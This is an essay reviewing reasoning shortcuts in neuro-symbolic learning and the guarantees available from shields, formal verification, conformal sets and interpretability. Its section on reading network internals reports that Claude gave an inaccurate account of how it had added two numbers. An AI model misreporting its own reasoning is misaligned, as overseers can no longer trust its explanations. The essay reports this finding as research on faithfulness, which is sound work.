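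Under the weakest supervision, a system can satisfy its rules with a trivial shortcut. Marra and colleagues describe a version of digit addition in which the sum isn't provided. The system gets three images, and its readings of the first two must add up to its reading of the third. Reading every image as 0 works, since 0 + 0 = 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats trivial solutions like this as a separate problem from mixed-up concepts. Such solutions are a particular risk with rules of the form "if P then Q", because a network that always predicts P is false satisfies the rule without having to learn Q.

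### Symmetries in the rules

A system can swap pedestrians and red lights because the ordinary driving rule treats them identically. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries. In its simplest example, a system has to match four kinds of image to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each number once. The only other constraint is that the numbers assigned to the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, as do those assigned to the images of 1 and 2. Eight matchings satisfy this, because swapping the numbers within either pair, or swapping the two pairs, leaves the sums unchanged. Labelling the image of 1 leaves two matchings, and also labelling the image of 0 leaves one.

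Takemura and colleagues show that testing whether any two concepts can be swapped does not detect every shortcut. Suppose three images represent 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks the rule, but labelling the images 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 still satisfies it.

They also searched for shortcuts in eight tasks, stopping at 10,000. They then fixed the meanings of the network's outputs one at a time until no shortcuts remained. The MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use simple objects, and the last two are driving tasks.

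| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each meaning is used once | Outputs fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 | About 7, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | 21 |
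| SDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 | Never succeeded |

On BDD-OIA, this procedure had to specify the meaning of every output, so the rules did not help identify any of the concepts. The figures for the last four tasks probably make the problem look worse than it is, because Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up examples for each. A full training set could rule out many of these shortcuts.

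*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) corrects the original definition of symmetry, which applies the same relabelling to every concept. That makes sense if the concepts are all digits, but not if some are colours and others are sizes. To fit CLE4EVR to this definition, every list of values had to be padded to the same length, which made 91 per cent of pairs of solutions look unrelated by symmetry. When Xu gave each concept its own relabelling, symmetry accounted for all of them. Xu also sees no natural way to apply the requirement that each meaning is used once to CLE4EVR or the driving tasks, so the table's figures for that requirement on those tasks mean little. Even after the correction, interchangeable values are still a major source of shortcuts.

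### Right answers from wrong concepts

MNIST-Half shows how a shortcut can prevent compositional generalisation. Its training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that classifies 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right, although it misclassifies three of the five digits. Given 3 + 4, a new combination of familiar digits, it outputs 5 instead of 7, even though the symbolic engine applies the correct addition rule without error.

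A driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians would still make every ordinary decision correctly, because it has to stop for either one. If the four possible situations (a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither) were equally common, each detector would be right only half the time. In emergencies, when the vehicle may cross red lights, half of its decisions would be wrong. It would wait at a red light it could safely cross, and it would drive on when there was a pedestrian in the road but no red light.

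A shortcut does no harm if the system only performs its training task. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. An agent that confuses the two objects plays this game just as well, but it can make mistakes when it reuses the concepts in other games.

Networks trained in the usual way do learn shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues cite many published examples. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models and called learning high-quality concepts "a far-from-solved problem".

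Even when many shortcuts are possible, training may not find one. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with digit images and examined 40,000 of their answers. In 94 cases, a network misread the digits but still gave the right answer. All 94 involved a product of zero, where misreading one digit often makes no difference (0 × 3 and 0 × 7 are both 0). When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, the shortcuts moved to products involving 7. The networks could have learned shortcuts for twelve other answers, but they learned none of them. Random misreadings would have produced about 6.2 such answers per training run, compared with the 9.4 that Xu found, so most of the 94 cases may have been random errors that happened not to change the answer.

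The problem gets worse when a system has to learn its rules as well as its concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. Suppose training never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. A system could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in training, but for 4 followed by 7 it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. With a fixed addition rule, the same misreading would give 0 + 1, which is correctly odd. A fixed rule therefore gives some protection on new combinations even when the concepts are wrong.

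### What the remedies cost and achieve

Marconato and colleagues used published experiments to compare the main remedies. The last column of the table shows whether each remedy removed every shortcut on BDD-OIA.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it can achieve | Worked on driving data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People label the concepts in training images | Can remove all shortcuts | No |
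| Prototypes | A few labelled examples of each concept | Can match full labelling if concepts look distinct | No |
| Several tasks | Answers for each task | Can remove all shortcuts if the tasks suit each other | Not tested |
| Separate processing | A way to isolate each object | Stops the network mixing up different objects | Not tested |
| Reconstruction | An extra network that redraws the input | Stops different things sharing a concept | Not tested |
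| Entropy term | Almost none | Encourages the network to use all its concepts | No |

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but labelling a few combinations may not be enough, because a flexible network could learn those and still misread the rest. There are often far too many combinations to label them all. Restricting the network to look at one object at a time reduces the number of labels needed, because it can then apply what it learns to any combination.

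Prototypes need fewer labels because the network compares each input with the average of a few labelled examples and chooses the closest concept. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image per digit is enough to choose between readings with the same sum. The method requires each concept to form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation, which handwritten digits do more easily than objects in a busy street.

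Adding tasks works only if they rule out the unintended readings. Suppose a system is trained on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and on which digit in each pair is larger. It can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues suggest replacing the comparisons with products, which they say leaves only the intended reading. But a system could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because order doesn't affect sums or products. Using sums, products and comparisons together excludes every alternative.

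Extra background knowledge has the same limitation. A rule that red and green lights cannot occur together would expose a network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, but only if some pedestrians appear beside green lights. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses information about how concepts relate as a preference instead of a strict rule. This improved results only when the information resolved an ambiguity left by the task labels.

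The remedies that need no labels mostly prevent concepts from merging. An entropy term rewards a network for spreading its predictions across all the concepts, which discourages it from reading every digit as 0. Reconstruction prevents it from reading two different digits as the same one. Neither can detect a network that has swapped 0 and 1, because such a network still uses both concepts and keeps them distinct.

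Even concept labels and prototypes didn't remove every shortcut on the driving data, so success with digits is weak evidence that a remedy will work for driving. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues found that the usual remedies often failed for systems that also learn their rules. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate without ensuring that the system learns the right rule.

### Making a system aware of its uncertainty

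If the data can't determine what a concept means, a system can at least report that it is uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as giving equal probability to all readings that fit the data equally well. In the driving example, whenever the car has to stop, the system would assign a probability of one-third each to "pedestrian", "red light" and "both". The pedestrian and red-light detectors would each report a probability of two-thirds. The car would still be certain to stop, since all three readings require it.

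As in the earlier traffic-light example, a network that treats the two concepts as independent can't represent this. It would give "go" a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 11 per cent.

One way to address this is to train several networks. The bears method trains five to ten concept extractors to give correct answers while making their concept predictions differ as much as possible. One might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but their predictions would have to match for any concept that the data determine. The averaged predictions are therefore uncertain about the ambiguous concepts and confident about the others. NeSyDM uses a single network that fills in the concepts gradually, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, it matches or beats bears at estimating uncertainty and at recognising concepts under new conditions.

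Neither method removes the shortcuts, but their uncertainty can help people choose which concepts to label. Correcting shortcuts took fewer labels when the concepts were chosen using the uncertainty of the bears method than when they were chosen using an ordinary neuro-symbolic system, whose confidence was often uninformative.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) introduce COCOCO in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*. The method adjusts a trained system to output sets of plausible concepts and answers instead of single guesses. A user can, for example, ask for sets that contain the truth at least 90 per cent of the time. COCOCO then removes anything inconsistent with the rules. If the possible sums are 10 and 13, it discards any pair of digits with a different sum.

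Setting the threshold requires some examples with concept labels, so the method still needs some labelling. The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so coverage for pedestrians in particular may fall below 90 per cent. If a network confidently misreads a common concept, the sets will probably have to be large to contain the correct concept, which makes them less useful but reveals the problem.

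### Whether pretrained models solve the problem

A vision-language model pretrained on huge numbers of captioned images doesn't have to work out what "pedestrian" means from stop and go labels. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act as a mixture of concept labels and many related tasks. Matching captions to images usually requires a model to distinguish people from traffic lights, so a complete swap of the two seems unlikely.

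Such models can make other mistakes, however. Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which the models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. They also cite work on "symbol hallucinations", in which a language model writes both the concepts and a program that uses them, and the program gives accurate answers even though the concepts are badly grounded. Marra and colleagues warn that systems that take their concepts from pretrained models can inherit mismatched meanings along with useful ones. The studies of basic concepts tested older models, so current ones may make fewer of these errors.

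Better recognition doesn't guarantee that the model's concepts match those of the rule's author. Someone pushing a bicycle might count as a pedestrian under a traffic rule but as a cyclist in most captions. Further training can also introduce a new shortcut. If developers fine-tune the model on stop and go labels alone, all 27 mappings still minimise the loss. Pretraining gives the network a good starting point, but that loss doesn't penalise it for moving away. Keeping some concept labels in the training data would add that penalty, and a separate labelled set would show whether the meanings had changed.

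## What the reliability and interpretability gains amount to

Even when learned symbols have the right meanings, how well they protect against errors depends on how a system uses them. A developer can use explicit rules to shape a network's training or to block its mistakes while it runs, but only blocking mistakes at run time can provide guarantees.

### From penalties to shields

Suppose a delivery robot in training gains 1 point for each parcel and loses 50 for falling down a flight of stairs. A route along the edge of the stairs lets it deliver one extra parcel per trip, with a 1 per cent chance of a fall. The extra parcel gains it 1 point and the risk of falling loses it 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to take the dangerous route. A large enough penalty would reverse that, but the robot's network could still misjudge a corridor it has never seen.

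A check at run time doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Marra and colleagues describe an explicit decision layer that compares each proposed action with a specification and can restrict, repair or reject it. Researchers call such a layer a shield when it supervises an agent's actions.

Suppose the robot moves a whole number of cells each second and can change its speed by at most one between one second and the next. If it moves at speed u and then brakes as hard as it can, it covers

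u + (u − 1) + … + 1 = u(u + 1)/2

cells before it stops. With d free cells left before the stairs, the shield allows speed u only if u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d. Otherwise it substitutes the highest speed that is both allowed and within reach.

| Free cells | Current speed | Network's proposal | Cells the proposal needs | Speed after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
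| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A shield that checked only one second ahead would have accepted the proposal in the top row, since moving three cells leaves one free. But the robot could then slow only to 2 and would go over the edge. The stopping rule prevents this because it always leaves a safe option. After the robot moves u cells, d − u remain, and slowing to u − 1 needs u(u + 1)/2 − u of them. This holds whatever the network proposes, so a shield can also protect a robot that is still learning by trial and error.

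The guarantee assumes that the robot perceives the stairs correctly. If its camera network reports one free cell too many, every move in the table still passes the check, and the third move takes the robot over the edge. The guarantee also assumes that the brakes work as described. On a wet floor, the robot might cover two cells instead of one on its second move and then fail to stop in time.

A designer can subtract a safety margin from d, but a large margin may stop the robot from reaching a door beside the stairs. Even a good margin leaves some risk. If the camera network takes one reading a second and overstates the distance by more than the margin once in 10,000 readings, the error occurs about once every three hours. Most of these errors would happen far from any stairs, but the shield's proof doesn't guarantee this. Marra and colleagues note that uncertain perception may call for probabilistic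 guarantees, and that looking further ahead can take much more computation.

Probabilistic guarantees have their own difficulties. COCOCO, for example, outputs sets of plausible concepts. Suppose a system using it has 20 concepts and a user wants all 20 sets to contain the truth at least 90 per cent of the time. In the simplest construction that Bortolotti and colleagues describe, each set must then contain the truth 99.5 per cent of the time, which makes the sets larger, though they also offer a construction that avoids this. The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same source as the examples used to set the thresholds. New combinations of familiar parts can break that requirement, so the guarantee may fail where compositional generalisation matters most.

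### Proofs about part of a system

The shield's proof covers the stopping rule but not the camera, or a remote-control function that sends commands straight to the motors. Verifying a network against rules about its concepts has a similar limit. Marconato and colleagues give the example of checking that a car always stops for pedestrians. If the network has learned the wrong meaning for "pedestrian", the check can succeed while the car ignores real pedestrians. Establishing when guarantees about components extend to the whole system is an open problem, according to Marra and colleagues.

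Ordinary software provides good evidence on this, because developers have attacked programs in which some parts had proofs and others didn't. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression software zlib, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte. The programmer behind kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* then had a Claude agent bombard it with malformed inputs. In nearly 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it:

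- The part that reads archive files had no proofs. It believed whatever size a file claimed to be, so a 156-byte file could make it request more memory than the computer had.
- Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on, adds 24 bytes to each request for memory of a certain kind. The computer's numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes produced a space of only 23 bytes, and the program could write past the end of it.

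Verified cryptography has a longer record. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL\*, a library that Firefox and Linux use. The library has 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source code and 1,800 unverified lines. Most of the bugs that users found were in the unverified lines. But the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, and had to change the code and its proofs to match.

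Bhargavan, who worked on both HACL\* and a newer library called libcrux, reports that no one has yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The consultancy Symbolic Software (2026) objects that this is little comfort to users, who got corrupted results from a bug in an unverified layer underneath. Both accounts can be true, because the proofs kept errors out of the parts they covered but users depended on the whole library.

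### Proofs for 123 libraries

Machine-checked software is the strongest case for symbolic guarantees, partly because it avoids symbol grounding. A program's input is a string of bytes, and a model of the processor defines exactly what counts as a crash, so no neural network has to interpret the input as it would with camera images.

Until recently, few projects had the resources for such proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, produced with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the purpose of these tests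 into a specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specification requires the program to exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes.

Testing can't establish that a program is correct for every input, since even a four-byte input has 4.3 billion possible values. Claude wrote proofs instead, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, verified them. The kernel is the small core program that checks whether each step is valid, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации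 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat. Claude patched some of these, so some proofs apply to the corrected code and not to the version people were using.

The specification leaves out a good deal:

- It covers 239 entry points, not every way of calling the libraries.
- It assumes a program that runs as a single thread, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory.
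- It relies on models of Linux and of RISC-V processors, and real hardware can misbehave in ways the models exclude.
- It doesn't require the program's output to be correct.

The specification doesn't require correct output, and this omission matters most to users. A banking program could credit a refund to the wrong customer, exit normally and still satisfy the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such errors, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

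Other projects are reducing some of these gaps. The RISC-V models exclude most desktop computers and servers, which use x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of much richer properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, including forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone steals the current keys. The team's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on specifications and a processor model that people have to trust, which total about 26,000 lines, or 520 pages at 50 lines a page.

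Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that developers should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. This is good advice, since "verified" suggests to most people that the program works. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficulty has moved to choosing the model and the specification, because proofs have become easier to produce. Developers can at least test a specification. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of the language's behaviour. OpenNET reports that the interpreter's results matched those of the standard one on 99.95 per cent of 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 mismatches were all known edge cases.

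The checking software can have bugs too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying its usual marks of approval beside a meaningless proof of a few lines. The bug was in a function for cutting up text, not in Lean's kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Keles reports that mathematicians and developers increasingly check new Lean proofs with a separate tool called comparator. Even so, machine-checked proofs are not weak evidence, since verified code across these projects has had remarkably few bugs of the kinds its proofs ruled out.

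### Checking a chatbot's answers

Guarantees are harder to obtain when both the specification and what it governs are in ordinary language. Amazon sells a neuro-symbolic checker for such cases, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model turns a company's written policy, such as its rules on parental leave, into logical rules that staff can review. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, the service also translates the answer into logic, and a solver tests it against the rules.

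Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99 per cent. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reported soundness above 99 per cent for a method that translates each statement several times and compares the versions. Soundness this high means the checker almost never approves an invalid statement. It doesn't measure how often the checker fails to approve a valid one, so a checker that approved nothing would have perfect soundness.

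Both figures come from Amazon, which sells the service. An independent test on policies that Amazon didn't choose would be more convincing, because the risk of mistranslation depends on how the policy and questions are worded.

### What a trace explains

A symbolic engine can record every step from the symbols to the decision. For a car that stops at a junction, the trace might read "no pedestrian, red light, therefore stop". Marra and colleagues point out that this is a faithful account of the symbolic computation. But it doesn't show how the network arrived at "red light". If the network has confused pedestrians with red lights, the trace will give a red light as the reason for stopping when there is only a pedestrian.

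The engine also has to be running when the system makes its decision, so a network trained with semantic loss produces no trace. The trace has to be short enough to read, because a complete record of a very large calculation would help a proof checker more than a person.

Within those limits, traces are useful for finding faults and for audits. Schuler and colleagues imagine an office assistant that records which version of the company's rules it applied to each request and what evidence it used. If the company changes its approval rules, an auditor can tell which decisions followed the old ones, and engineers can retest only the affected step. Schuler and colleagues present this as a design and have not measured how well it works.

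### Whether modules do what their labels say

The heat maps that modules pass on in a neural module network may not show how the network reached its answer, even though they appear to. If training rewards only right answers, a flexible "count" module could count the dogs from the whole picture while "find[dogs]" highlights a patch of grass.

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Sanjay Subramanian and colleagues tested whether each module's output matched what its name implied, using statements about pairs of photographs and questions about passages of text. The outputs often didn't match, so the layout of modules was not a faithful account of how the network reached its answers. One cause was that the networks used a pretrained model whose representation of each word already contained information about the rest of the sentence. A module that should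 have received only "dogs" could therefore use information from the whole statement.

The modules became much more faithful when some were trained on the correct intermediate outputs and flexible modules were replaced with simpler ones that could do only their own job. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly, but they required extra labels, which module networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

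### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network whose first part predicts concepts that people have named and whose second part makes the final decision from those predictions alone. Unlike most systems in this field, it learns its concepts from direct labels. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named the design in 2020, tested it on knee X-rays, where it used concepts such as bone spurs to grade the severity of arthritis. They also tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the birds, their best bottleneck model was about 80 per cent accurate, compared with about 82 per cent for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, it was at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

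The design lets a person correct a concept and rerun the final step. If the model misses a bone spur, for example, a radiologist can add it, and the grade changes. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections by copying the right values from the data set's labels, rather than having radiologists make them. The experiment therefore shows that correct information makes the grade more accurate, but it didn't test whether a busy doctor would notice which concept was wrong.

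The concepts can also carry information beyond what their names describe, which is called leakage. Suppose a model has only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Neither concept helps with a 9 or a 0. But the network might give the 9 a score of 0.10 for "is a 4", because the two look alike, and give the 0 a score of 0.01. A second part of the model, trained on such scores, can learn that a score of 0.10 tends to mean the digit is odd. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues tested a model with these two concepts and found this effect. The model did better than chance on digits other than 4 and 5.

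Leakage makes explanations misleading, because the decision depends on small differences that have nothing to do with 4s or 5s. It also means that correcting a score can make the answer worse. Changing the 9's score from 0.10 to the right value, 0, deletes the hidden information. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes most of this information but usually lowers accuracy. A fixed symbolic rule, such as addition, leaves less room for leakage than a trained second part, because it can't be trained to use the hidden information. A system with a fixed rule can still learn reasoning shortcuts.

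### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple formula. Everyone received the same predictions, but some participants also saw the formula. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what it would predict. However, they were no more likely to follow its predictions when these were good, and they were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

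Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with images in 2022. They showed nearly 1,000 people four kinds of explanation for image classifiers, including some from models designed to be interpretable. The explanations increased people's trust even when the prediction was wrong, and did little to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2023 that people wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts, but the model for identifying birds has 112.

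None of these experiments gave people the trace of a neuro-symbolic system. The missing study would recruit people who do the relevant work, such as radiologists or claims assessors, and show some of them only the system's answers and others the answers with a trace. It would measure how many errors each group caught and how long they took. Mättas and colleagues treat the faithfulness of a trace and its usefulness to people as different kinds of claim, and record separately whether a paper measured a claim or only made it. The experiment with the simple formula for flat prices is a reason not to assume that a faithful trace is useful to people, since that formula was completely transparent.

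### Reading the internals of an end-to-end network

Researchers can also study an ordinary network directly. To find out whether it uses the information a decoder can recover, they have to change something inside the network and observe the effect.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model, a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose components often corresponded to recognisable ideas. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a component for Texas became active before the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas activity with activity for California changed the answer to Sacramento. This intervention provides much better evidence than a decoder does, because it shows that the intermediate idea affected the answer.

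The same study gives a reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had done the calculation, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A symbolic engine's trace can't be wrong in this way because it records the steps themselves.

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, on a model that is now several generations old. People also have to interpret and name the components, so a component called "Texas" raises the same question about meaning as a symbol called "pedestrian".

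| Question | Symbolic trace | Concept bottleneck | Analysis of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the decision follow from the concepts? | Answers it exactly | Answers it if the second part is simple and nothing leaks | Answers it for some inputs |
| Why did the network report this concept? | Doesn't answer it | Doesn't answer it | Sometimes answers it |
| What if this concept had been different? | Answers it when someone reruns the engine | Answers it unless information leaks | Answers it approximately |
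| Does the concept mean what its name says? | Needs labelled examples | Needs labelled examples | Gives clues, but still needs examples |

Engineers can combine these methods. Marra and colleagues suggest studying the neural part of a neuro-symbolic system by analysing circuits or training replacement models. For example, if a car's trace shows a red light at an empty junction, an engineer could examine which parts of the image led to that result, then alter them to see whether the result changes. A vision network that only has to recognise a few dozen concepts should also be easier to analyse than a large language model.
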